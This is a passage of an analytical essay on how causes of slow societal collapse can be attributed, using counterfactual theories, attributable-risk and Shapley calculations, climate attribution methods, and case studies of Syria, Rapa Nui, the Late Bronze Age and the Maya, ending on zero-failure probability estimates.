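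In 1973 Lewis dealt with preemption by tracing chains of causes. If the drought caused the hunger, and the government would not have fallen without the hunger, then the drought is a cause of the fall, even if a backup cause would otherwise have brought the government down. To judge the second link, he supposed that the drought happened but somehow didn't cause hunger, so it still kept the backup from acting. This works when the first cause stops the backup early. It fails for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is already in the air and would break the bottle even if Suzy's rock vanished just before hitting it.

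The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general solution in 2005. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each variable responds to the others. To test a cause, one may hold some other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If one holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, if one holds fixed that the creditors never called in their loans and removes the drought, the government survives, so the drought is a cause.

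The definition gives the intuitive answer only after somebody has written the equations. An engineer can write them for a bottle or an electrical circuit, but writing them for a government would require knowing how it would have behaved under combinations of hunger, debt and foreign pressure that never occurred. Versions of the definition also differ on overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been sufficient alone. The 2005 version counts each as a cause, while Halpern's 2015 revision counts the two together as the cause and each as only part of it.

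### Causes that work only in combination

Twenty-two of the thirty countries collapsed only because they had both stressors. Mackie's 1965 account of causation suits such cases well. In his example, investigators conclude that an electrical short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. It wasn't necessary for a fire either, since an overturned stove could have started one. But it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For the drought, the structure is:

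Collapse occurs if and only if (drought and weak institutions and X) or Y

X stands for whatever else was needed, and Y for all the other ways such a country can collapse. X matters because seventy of the hundred countries had both stressors and survived. They may have been able to buy food from a good harvest abroad, or had a capable leader. A claim that drought and weak institutions "cause collapse" is therefore incomplete, and researchers rarely know what X includes.

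Lewis raised two objections to accounts of this type. A sufficient set of conditions stays sufficient when something irrelevant is added, and it is surprisingly hard to define a set that contains nothing irrelevant. Symptoms can also meet the definition of a cause. A falling barometer, together with the laws of nature and the state of the instrument, may be enough to imply that a storm will come, but it does not cause the storm. In a declining country, rich families may move their money abroad because they see trouble coming. This capital flight could regularly precede collapse without contributing to it, or it could be an important cause, and the order of events alone does not show which.

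Probabilities do not remove this difficulty, because an event can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. Lewis imagines two terrorists who each place an unreliable bomb on a different aircraft. One bomb explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The other bomb also made that headline more likely, but it played no part in the disaster. Similarly, a drought may raise the risk of collapse in a country that then collapses for an unrelated reason, such as a disputed succession.

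### Can each cause be given a share?

Epidemiologists and climate scientists often measure a cause's contribution by the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). If p₁ is the probability of an outcome with the cause and p₀ the probability without it, then:

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

For a country with both stressors, the drought's fraction is 1 − 6/30, or 80%, and the fraction for weak institutions is 1 − 4/30, or about 87%. The drought was needed in 24 of the 30 collapses and weak institutions in 26. The two fractions add up to about 167% because the 22 collapses that needed both are counted twice. So even if the drought was responsible for 80% of the risk, other causes can be responsible for more than 20%.

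One way to make the shares add up comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than separately. His method imagines that the members join one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. The two stressors together raise the risk from 2% to 30%, so there are 28 points to divide:

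- If the drought comes first, it adds 2 points (from 2% to 4%), and weak institutions then add 26.
- If weak institutions come first, they add 4 points (from 2% to 6%), and the drought then adds 24.

The drought's average is 13 points and that of weak institutions is 15, which makes 28.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, members who always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. When two games are combined, each member's share must also be the sum of their shares in the two games. These rules are reasonable for dividing money, but the averaging gives equal weight to both orders, and no fact about the country makes that weighting right. If the country's institutions had been weak for a century before the drought began, one could argue that only the second order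 happened and that the drought added 24 points.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the analyst splits weak institutions into two causes, corrupt courts and an empty treasury, and neither has any effect without the other. There are now three causes and six possible orders. The drought adds 24 points in the two orders where it comes last and only 2 points in the other four. Its average falls from 13 points to about 9.3, although nothing about the drought or the country has changed.

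These are some of the answers one could give to the question of how much of the collapse the drought caused:

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Drought's share |
|---|---|---|
| Points added when institutions are strong, out of the 28 | 2/28 | 7% |
| Shapley share, with institutions listed as two defects | 9.3/28 | 33% |
| Shapley share of the whole 30% risk | 13/30 | 43% |
| Shapley share of the 28 points | 13/28 | 46% |
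| Collapses that would not have happened without the drought | 24/30 | 80% |
| Points added when institutions are weak, out of the 28 | 24/28 | 86% |

A sentence such as "drought caused 40% of the collapse" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker says how the 40% was calculated. The meaning would be clear if causes simply added up, as when two rivers fill a reservoir and 40% of the water comes from one of them. But causes of collapse are probably more like the length and width of a field, which multiply to give its area, so no share of the area can be assigned to the length. The statement "where institutions were weak, the drought raised the risk from 6% to 30%" doesn't require a rule for dividing credit, and it is more informative than any of the percentages in the table.

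All of these calculations also treat the stressors as separate, which they may not be. Suppose the drought ruined the institutions, because farmers stopped paying taxes and the government stopped paying judges. Without the drought, the country would have had neither stressor, and its risk would have been 2% instead of 6%. The drought's FAR rises from 80% to 93%, while the FAR of weak institutions stays at 87%. Over several decades, the stressors are likely to affect each other.

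### Stresses, triggers and crises

Researchers who study "polycrisis" try to describe how such causes interact. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became popular after the World Economic Forum's 2023 meeting in Davos. Researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, define it more narrowly as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects (quoted in Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Polycrisis*).

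In the Cascade Institute's model, stresses are slow pressures that build up in a system and weaken the processes that keep it stable. A trigger then pushes the weakened system out of its usual state, and a crisis is the sudden, harmful instability that follows. The researchers picture a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a smaller push sends the ball over the edge. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included opaque securities backed by overpriced houses and the many financial ties between large banks. The trigger was the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. In the model, a stress and a trigger multiply each other's effects, much as drought and weak institutions do in the example.

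The model also covers links between systems. An ageing population stresses both health care and the economy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 triggered crises in both energy and food. A stress in one system can also produce a trigger in another, as when climate change disturbs animal habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar species, which can expose them to a new virus. Two crises may also keep making each other worse.

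Such a scheme helps researchers list possible connections, but it does not show which ones are real. Mark and colleagues report the objections that crises often lead to new solutions and closer cooperation, and that people tend to see links between phenomena that are only weakly related. The second objection is especially serious for slow processes, because unrelated harms that last for decades are likely to overlap by chance. Slow crises that happen at the same time are therefore poor evidence of a shared cause. The World Economic Forum's maps of global risks have a related weakness, because their links come from surveys that ask business leaders and other experts which risks go together.

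Mark and colleagues object to the Cascade Institute's definition of a crisis as a departure from equilibrium, because societies and ecosystems are always changing and may have no equilibrium to leave. They prefer to define a crisis as a period of high and rising risk in which people must make urgent decisions, which includes the Cuban missile crisis even though nuclear war never happened. Their definition is more useful for studying slow catastrophes, because the institute's requires a sudden change and so might exclude a society that loses a little every year. The institute's researchers recognise that great harm can also come from stability, and give slavery and imperialism as examples.

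### A framework for global catastrophes

Polycrisis research mostly deals with harms much smaller than a global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues connect it to global catastrophic risk with a framework of hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. They treat vulnerability as a property of a system and amplification as a process that occurs after a hazard strikes. In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The vulnerability was that so much trade depended on one canal, and the amplification was the spread of delays. In the two-stressor example, the drought is the hazard and weak institutions are the vulnerability. The two stressors' separate effects would add up to a risk of only 8%, so amplification accounts for most of the jump to 30%.

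Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that three trends are making the world more vulnerable: closer connections between countries, less diversity in things like crops and suppliers, and greater dependence on technology that no one person fully understands. All three also have benefits, and often protect against small shocks. Risks can also be latent, which means they lie dormant until conditions change. For example, people have already burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. This does little harm to an industrial society that can drill deeper, but it could prevent survivors of a collapse from industrialising again. Someone studying only the causes of the original collapse would miss this risk.

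The framework does not assign shares of responsibility, and Arnscheidt and colleagues say it isn't a complete causal model. Their remarks on climate change suggest why shares would be hard to assign. A small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel, the economy makes extraction highly profitable, and the demand comes from billions of people with limited choices. If each of these were necessary for most of the emissions, each would have a FAR near 100%. Arnscheidt and colleagues also acknowledge that describing a risk as a hazard with some probability works poorly when hazards move slowly or set each other off.

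### Does every slow catastrophe have a trigger?

Whether a closer look at the record would reveal a trigger for a slow catastrophe depends partly on how "trigger" is defined. The Cascade Institute's researchers allow the last small addition to a stress to count as a trigger, like the straw that breaks the camel's back, so any system that crosses a threshold has one. Mark and colleagues define a trigger as brief, fairly local and comparatively large. In their example of a bridge, corrosion of the supports is a stress and a burst of extreme wind is a trigger. If the corroded bridge falls on a calm day, it has crossed a threshold without a trigger in their sense. Where there is no threshold, as in a population that shrinks by 0.29% every year, there is no trigger even under the broader definition.

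Historians can nearly always find an event that looks like a trigger. Suppose riots, bank failures, assassinations and similar shocks strike a country twice a year on average, at random. The chance that at least one falls in the twelve months before any given date is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A researcher who searches the year before a government fell will therefore probably find one, even if shocks had nothing to do with the fall. To show that the shock mattered, the researcher would need to trace how it led to the fall or show that similar governments survived without such a shock.

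Even a real trigger may explain only when a collapse happened. Suppose a country will remain fragile for thirty years, and shocks large enough to topple it arrive once every five years on average. Without the shock that toppled it at the start of that period, there would still have been a 99.8% chance of another within the thirty years, so the trigger explains the date of the collapse and the fragility explains why there was one. If such shocks arrive only once every 500 years on average, the chance of another is about 6%, and the country would most likely have recovered its strength first. The trigger then also explains why the country collapsed at all. Historians who disagree about whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand are partly disagreeing about how often Europe produced crises of that kind and how long it would have remained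 so dangerous.

The date of a collapse can matter too, because a government that survives for five more years may use that time to repair its courts. In his later theory, Lewis counted an event as a cause if changes to it would have changed whether, when or how the effect happened. This makes a trigger a cause even if it only makes a collapse happen sooner. It also makes almost everything a cause to some degree, so the theory is little help in finding which causes mattered most.

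### How climate scientists attribute extreme weather

Climate scientists face a similar problem when people ask whether global warming caused a particular heatwave or flood. Many things contribute to any extreme event, and there is no world without greenhouse gas emissions to compare ours with. Scientists have developed two main ways to answer.

In the probabilistic approach, researchers run a climate model many times with the greenhouse gases that people have emitted and many times without them. They count how often an event at least as extreme as the real one occurs in each set of runs, and use the counts to calculate the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), the share of the event's risk that is due to those emissions. Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen used this approach in 2004 to study the 2003 European heatwave. They found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled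 the risk of a summer that hot, which means a FAR of at least 50%.

How much a cause contributed can depend on whether the question is about an event's size or its likelihood. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the 2010 Russian heatwave was mainly natural, while Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% chance that Moscow's July heat record would not have occurred without warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both conclusions could be right. Natural variation accounted for most of the difference between that July's temperature and a normal July's. But a small rise in the average makes rare extremes much more common, and warming had made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

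In the storyline approach, scientists take the weather pattern as given and ask how warming changed its effects. Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued for it in 2015, partly because models simulate temperature and moisture much better than they simulate winds and storm tracks. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so scientists can estimate how much more rain a particular storm dropped because of warming without knowing whether warming made such storms more common. This resembles Lewis's advice to keep history the same until just before the event.

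Critics reply that a storyline can mislead because it leaves out how likely the storm itself is. Suppose a certain type of storm used to strike in 12% of years and caused a flood half the time, so floods came in 6% of years. If warming makes the storm cause a flood three-quarters of the time but also makes it rarer, so that it strikes in 8% of years, floods still come in 6% of years. The storyline would correctly show that warming made this storm more dangerous, but it would be wrong to conclude that floods had become more frequent.

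Both approaches need a model that can simulate the world without the cause. Climate scientists have one because the physics of air and water is the same with or without emissions, and they can check their models against many decades of daily weather. Nobody has comparable equations for how judges, soldiers and grain merchants behave, and people may change their behaviour when they learn what others expect of them. Researchers build simulations of societies, but they have few collapses to check them against. A simulation that reproduces those few may do so for the wrong reasons, and so give a wrong answer when researchers remove a cause such as drought.

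Good climate attribution can't make up for this gap. Suppose that warming raised the chance of the drought from 10% to 30%, a FAR of 67%, in a country whose institutions would have been weak with or without warming. By the earlier figures, the risk of collapse is 13.2% with warming (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6%) and 8.4% without it (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 6%), so the FAR of warming for the collapse is only 36%. If the true risk for a country with weak institutions and no drought were 12% instead of 6%, that FAR would fall by almost half, to 21%, even if the climate scientists were exactly right about the drought. That risk can only be estimated from the history of other societies.

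A historian can build a storyline more easily than a simulation of a whole society. The historian starts with the collapse as it happened and asks what one change would have done at each step, such as whether the army would have stayed loyal if one year's harvest had been normal. Letters, accounts and grain prices may provide evidence about a single step. But this method holds the weak institutions fixed, so it cannot show how much they contributed. Each further step away from the real course of events also relies more on judgement, and studying a stressor that built up over a century requires many such steps.

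## How well have the causes of past collapses been established?

In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 causes that scholars had proposed for the fall of Rome, including lead poisoning, gout, Christianity, capitalism and communism. Some of these causes could have acted together, but the length of the list suggests that historians have found it much easier to propose causes than to rule them out.

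Ruling out causes requires good measurements, and few past societies left any. The Syrian civil war is an exception because it began in 2011, in a country with rain gauges and satellite coverage, and many witnesses are still alive. Although the disaster was national rather than global, it is a real example of the problem described in the previous section, since drought, debt, bad government and repression all came before it.

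### Drought and the Syrian civil war

Colin Kelley and colleagues published the best-known climate explanation of Syria's civil war in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015). They argued that greenhouse gas emissions made a severe drought more likely, that the drought drove farming families into the cities, and that their arrival added to the hardship behind the uprising. They estimated that human influence had made a three-year drought of that severity two to three times as likely. Hendrix (2017), a political scientist, found the link between emissions and drought convincing but thought the paper had done very little to show that the drought caused the conflict.

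Selby, Dahi and colleagues examined all three links in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017). They agreed that the northeast had suffered an extreme drought. In the winter of 2007–08, Qamishli received 25% of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor only 12%. But rainfall there was near or above normal by 2009–10, and Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than average over the three dry years.

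They also disputed the long-term drying trend on which the climate calculation depended. Only five of the 25 weather stations in Kelley's data showed a significant decline in rainfall, and the region as a whole had no significant trend between 1931 and 1998. Most of the apparent trend came from one dry decade, 1999 to 2008, at the end of the record. Rainfall in dry regions varies widely from decade to decade, so anyone who fits a straight line to it can easily mistake a dry decade for a lasting change.

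Kelley and colleagues replied that the recent drying was outside the range of natural variation, according to *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), a summary of 25 articles on the dispute. Peter Gleick, a water researcher who had made a similar argument in 2014, objected that Selby's team looked only at rainfall, although crops also depend on heat, soil moisture and groundwater. His objection is fair, but it makes the drought's cause harder to establish. Syrian farmers had been pumping out groundwater for decades with their government's encouragement, so a drought defined partly by groundwater is partly the result of policy.

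The second link depends on how many people moved. Kelley and colleagues wrote that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million. Selby and colleagues traced that number to a short news report quoting a single Syrian official, who they suspect meant people affected rather than displaced. The United Nations and the Syrian government usually estimated 40,000 to 60,000 families, or very roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Even this includes people who would have left anyway, since about 135,000 a year were already moving from the countryside to the towns between 2000 and 2005. By Selby's rough calculation, migration from the northeast accounted for 4% to 12% of Syria's urban growth between 2003 and 2010, whereas Kelley's figures implied about half. The 1.5 million refugees from Iraq added far more people.

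There were also other shocks besides the drought. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342% overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200% to 450%. A severe late frost also damaged the 2008 wheat crop, and the US embassy blamed it more than the drought for the poor harvest in Hasakah, the worst-hit province.

Selby and colleagues conclude that the subsidy cuts probably mattered more than the drought, because farmers irrigated most of Hasakah's wheat and needed fuel to do so. This is reasonable, but they inferred it from how the farms worked rather than measuring it. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because farmers need to pump more water in a dry year and the price of diesel rose just when that need was greatest.

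*The Drought-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund, 2025) used weather data, satellite images and interviews with Syrian farmers in Turkey to check whether farming had collapsed. It found that the drought had led farmers to abandon little land. Farmers left more fields fallow during the drought, but by 2010 they were using about 90% of the cultivable land, close to a record. The 90% figure comes from *UN University Report Challenges Climate Change as Sole Trigger*, the announcement of the study by the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH).

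A recovery of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that farming had collapsed. The recovery is weaker evidence about migration, because a satellite can detect a growing crop but not who planted it. A family that lost everything in 2008 could have been living in a Damascus suburb while a richer neighbour farmed its land. UNU-INWEH also reports that farmers abandoned 19% of Syrian cropland between 2001 and 2016, and treats this as a decline that began well before the drought. That may be right, but the period includes more than five years of war, so the total alone does not show when the decline began.

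The third link, from migration to protest, has the least evidence. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan. She heard in only one of them that migrants from the northeast had taken part in the early protests. Other interviewees recalled that the migrants kept to their work and went home when the trouble started. Gleick criticised the interviews as too few and questioned how Fröhlich had chosen the interviewees. Most of them were also living in a single refugee camp. In March 2011 local leaders in Daraa, where the mass protests began, gave the president's envoy 13 demands. These included political freedoms, the removal of certain officials and cheaper fuel, but none concerned drought or migrants.

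The best evidence for the third link comes from *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019), which used the brightness of lights at night as a substitute for population counts. Areas under climatic stress became dimmer during the drought, which suggests that people left. Sunni Arab areas that became brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to see protests, as one would expect if newcomers had added to local grievances. But Iraqi refugees and better electricity supplies also make a town brighter, and Angermayr and colleagues note that the general association between brightness and protest disappears once the analysis controls for other factors.

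Part of the disagreement is over what role climate is claimed to have played in the war. Selby and colleagues found that writers variously described it as the final spark, the main cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor of unspecified importance. No evidence could refute the last of these, because a contribution can always be too small to detect. They therefore asked whether the published evidence established a link, and concluded that it did not. They added that this does not prove the drought played no part.

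Eklund (2026), in *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation*, describes the evidence for the main claims about climate's role in the Syrian war as inconclusive after about a decade of work. López Bremme and Regilme (2025), in *Climate Change, Ecocide, and the Rise of Environmental Refugees*, still analyse the war as a "climate-exacerbated state collapse", though they reject a simple chain of causes. *The Syrian Revolution*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that Syria had suffered droughts for decades, so any such account must explain why the uprising came in 2011 and not before.

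The drought was certainly severe, and it almost certainly caused some migration. The evidence that farming collapsed is now poor, and the evidence that migrants helped start the uprising is thin. A causal chain like this is also less likely to be right than it looks. If each of the three links independently had a 70% chance of being right, there would be only a 34% chance that all three were.

### Did Rapa Nui collapse?

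Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, used to be the standard example of a society that destroyed itself by destroying its environment. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) brought the story to a wide audience. In this account, Polynesian settlers found a forested island and cut down the trees to clear fields, build canoes and move their giant stone statues. The soil then eroded, and without large canoes the islanders could no longer fish in deep water. Famine and war followed, and the population, which Diamond thought had reached 15,000 or more, crashed in the seventeenth century. When the first Europeans arrived in 1722, they found a few thousand people on an island with almost no trees.

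Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so any estimate of the crash depends on an estimate of how many people once lived there. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues estimated the earlier population from satellite images of rock gardens, plots that the islanders covered with stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. They found less than one square kilometre of gardens, far less than earlier researchers had assumed, and calculated that the island could have fed about 4,000 people. If the population was never much larger than that, there was no great crash before the Europeans came.

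A second test came from DNA. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum. The remains date from between 1670 and 1950, according to The Hindu's *Rapa Nui genomes restore the real history of an old, troubled people*. When a population crashes, everyone born later descends from the few survivors, so their genomes are less varied and any two of them share longer stretches of identical DNA. Geneticists can use these patterns to estimate the population's size in earlier generations, even without remains from the time of the crash.

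The 15 genomes showed no sign of a crash in the seventeenth century. According to Scimex's summary, *No genomic evidence for 17th century 'ecocide' on Rapa Nui*, the population was small and grew steadily until the 1860s. Slave raiders from Peru then carried off a large part of it, and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 only 111 people were left. Rapa Nui did suffer a demographic catastrophe, but it was sudden, had outside causes and can be dated.

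The genetic result rests on a small sample of fifteen people and on statistical simulations of how different population histories would affect DNA. These methods also estimate the number of people who left descendants, which is smaller than the number alive, and they might miss a brief or modest decline. But a fall from 15,000 to 3,000 would be neither brief nor modest, and the rock gardens provide independent evidence against it. The seventeenth-century collapse now looks unlikely. The forest did disappear, although some archaeologists blame rats that ate the palm seeds as well as people who cut down the trees.

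For the study of causes, this failure is more serious than the one in Syria, where researchers disagree about why a real war happened. On Rapa Nui, they spent decades explaining a collapse that probably never happened. Neither the counterfactual test nor an attributable fraction can reveal such a mistake, because both assume that the outcome occurred. José Víctor Moreno-Mayar suggested in a University of Copenhagen statement (2024) that the story lasted partly because it belongs to a colonial narrative in which supposedly primitive people could not manage their own resources.

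### Which came first in the Late Bronze Age?

States undoubtedly fell at the end of the Bronze Age. Around 1200 BC the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and attackers destroyed the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Egyptian inscriptions describe raiders whom historians call the Sea Peoples. Scholars have blamed these raiders, drought, earthquakes, rebellion and the breakdown of trade, separately and in various combinations.

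The evidence for drought comes partly from pollen. When the climate becomes drier, plants that need a lot of water give way to hardier ones, and the pollen changes from one layer of sediment to the next. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (2013) compares pollen records from Hala Sultan Tekke in Cyprus and Gibala-Tell Tweini in Syria. Both indicate dry conditions from about 1200 to 850 BC, and the two series match best with no time lag between them (a correlation of 0.626). This is good evidence that the drought affected the whole area. However, the study describes the drought's onset only as "chronologically close" to the crisis and does not show that it began before the attacks.

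Radiocarbon dates are often too imprecise to show whether a drought began before a city was destroyed. If the best estimates put the start of the drought ten years before the destruction, with a standard error of 40 years for the drought and 10 years for the destruction, the chance that the drought came first is only about 60%. If it came second, it cannot have been a cause, however closely the two events seem to match on a graph. The length of this drought is also puzzling, because Phoenician cities such as Tyre grew rich from trade well before 850 BC, so a dry climate was evidently not enough to keep the region poor.

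Tree rings can date a drought to within a few years. In 2023 Sturt Manning and colleagues studied juniper timbers from a burial mound at Gordion in central Turkey. From the width of the rings and the carbon in them, they identified three severely dry years in a row, from 1198 to 1196 BC, give or take three years. Hittite granaries could probably cover one failed harvest, but perhaps not three. But archaeologists cannot date the abandonment of Hattusa, the Hittite capital, nearly as precisely. The Hittites were also short of food before the drought. The pharaoh Merneptah, who came to the throne around 1213 BC, recorded sending them grain to keep their country alive. The drought may have brought down a state that was already failing, or it may have come after the court had left Hattusa.

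The most detailed new climate record covers another famous collapse, that of the Classic Maya in Mexico and Central America. In 2025 Daniel James and colleagues published a study of a stalagmite from a cave in Yucatán, in which they could distinguish wet and dry seasons within individual years. They found eight wet-season droughts between 871 and 1021 AD that each lasted at least three years, including one of 13 years. Maya sculptors carved exact dates on monuments, so researchers can compare climate and politics almost year by year.

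This comparison supports a role for drought, but not a simple one. Cities in northern Yucatán had much the same weather but stopped putting up dated monuments at different times, so differences in trade, water storage or government presumably mattered too. Cities that stopped carving monuments also did not necessarily lose their people. The stalagmite record begins in 871, when several of the great cities further south had already declined. Tikal's last known monument dates from 869.

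### Societies that did not fall

Most studies of collapse begin with a society that fell and look for what went wrong beforehand. This makes almost any common misfortune look like a cause. Suppose a historian studies 40 societies that collapsed and finds that 30 of them had a severe drought first. This seems impressive, but it means little without the societies that survived. If there were 160 of those, the same finding could have opposite meanings:

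| Droughts among the 160 survivors | Collapse rate with drought | Collapse rate without drought |
|---|---|---|
| 120 had one | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 40 had one | 30 of 70 (43%) | 10 of 130 (8%) |

In the first row, drought makes no difference to the chance of collapse, and in the second it makes collapse more than five times as likely. A historian who looks only at the 40 collapses cannot tell which row is correct.

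Even a few places that survived the same stress can help show why others collapsed. The drought of 2007–09 also struck southeastern Turkey and northern Iraq, where rainfall dropped more than in Syria. According to UNU-INWEH, better water management protected parts of Turkey from similar stress. Such comparisons are informative but never perfect, since Turkey also differed from Syria in wealth, politics and control of the upper Euphrates.

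In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021), the historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued that researchers across this field had concentrated on disasters and neglected societies that coped with a changing climate or even gained from it. During the cold period that began in the sixth century, for example, parts of the eastern Mediterranean received more winter rain, and farming there expanded. They found that people had come through such periods in several ways, including trade, migration, political reform and the use of new opportunities.

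Degroot and colleagues also objected that researchers often apply a climate average for a whole continent or century to one town in one decade. In the Syrian dispute, for example, Kelley's rainfall data covered all or part of 15 countries, while the argument about migration concerned one corner of Syria. Many researchers also trust a few written sources without asking who wrote them and why.

They propose that before a study claims that climate affected a society, it should show that the climate changed at the right place and time, explain step by step how the change affected people's lives, consider other explanations, and state how uncertain each step is. They also recommend teams that include specialists in both climate and human history. Selby and colleagues likewise criticized the Syrian studies for discussing migration and war without drawing on the social scientists who study them.

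These rules would have exposed the weak steps in the Syrian argument much earlier, but they would not have supplied the missing evidence, such as a survey of why families left Hasakah in 2008. Looking for resilient societies is also risky, because a researcher who picks cases for their success will overestimate how well people usually cope. Choosing cases before knowing how they ended would avoid this, but that is difficult for historians.

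The surviving evidence is also biased, and better research design can do little about it. *Long Term Population, City Size and Climate Trends in the Fertile Crescent*, a study of settlement in the Near East, explains that low rainfall leaves gaps in the sediment records of lakes and marshes there, and that suitable caves are scarce. Climate evidence is therefore thinnest in some of the places where a drought would do most harm. Written evidence can also be patchy. The clay tablets of the Mycenaean palaces survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them. They record what officials were doing in the last months but almost nothing from the decades before, when any slow decline would have taken place.

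### What large datasets add

One way to avoid picking cases is to list as many states as possible, with the dates when each began and ended, so that states that survived a drought count as much as those that did not. Earlier lists were small. Samuel Arbesman analysed 42 empires from before 600 AD and found that their risk of ending did not change with age. Luke Kemp's Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, described in his chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), covers more than 440 states over about 5,000 years, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021.

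With more cases, researchers can find patterns they would miss in a few dozen. In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. This contradicts Arbesman's result, though the two studies used different lists and different criteria for what counts as one state. If the 2023 finding is right, many states probably became more fragile with time, as they would under slow stressors. But a state's age is only weak evidence of which stressors were responsible, and MOROS does not yet record why states ended.

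Kemp acknowledges that the dates involve a lot of judgement. A state qualifies if it had lasting institutions that could impose rules on a territory larger than one city. Its start and end dates are those on which experts roughly agree, but the experts seldom explain what they mean by an end. Scholars often date the end of the Bronze Age states to 1177 BC, although the process took decades. An "end" in MOROS can be a complete breakdown of government and economy, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Millions of people might die in a complete breakdown, while most farmers would have noticed little when Rome became an empire.

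This makes a large difference to any estimate of risk. Suppose states lasted 200 years on average and their risk of ending was constant. A state would have a 39% chance of ending within a century (1 − e^(−0.5)). If only one in five of those endings was a real collapse, the chance of a collapse would be 9.5% (1 − e^(−0.1)). Kemp hopes to separate the two kinds of ending in a later version, by asking experts and reviewing the literature on each state. Until then, comparing MOROS with climate records could show whether drought is associated with changes of rule, but much less about whether it is associated with collapse.

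The states in such a list are also not independent cases. The Hittites, Ugarit and the Mycenaean palaces traded with one another and fell within a few decades of each other, so they could count as several collapses or as one. Counting them separately overstates the evidence for a shared cause. If they are treated as one collapse, researchers have far fewer cases with which to test any cause, and they are assuming that the collapses were connected, which is part of what they want to find out.

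The most harmful decision for the study of slow catastrophes may be which cases to leave out. Kemp excluded 30 societies because they may not have been states, or because experts disputed their dates or could not fix them to within decades. These include the Maya, Rapa Nui, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, which are among the most famous cases in the debate. Leaving them out is sensible in a dataset of dates, but a society that faded over a century is much harder to date than one that fell to an invading army, so the rule is likely to remove gradual declines more often than sudden ones.

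## How much can be learned from a record that contains no catastrophe?

Hundreds of states have ended, but none of them took the whole of modern civilisation down with it. The absence of such a collapse does not prove safety, though people easily mistake it for proof. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, recall a Canadian broadcast in which one speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. A record without failures can rule out high probabilities of failure, but only under assumptions that slow processes tend to break.

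### What zero events rule out

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder it is to explain a record of zero. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

If n independent trials produce no events, statisticians use the rule of three, which treats 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p, the probability of an event in each trial. If p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

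Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the rule with a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the upper bound on the reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so 167 patients without one don't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

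The rule of three gives an upper limit and not a best estimate. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived an estimate by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the trials begin. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events, this becomes:

1/(n + 2)

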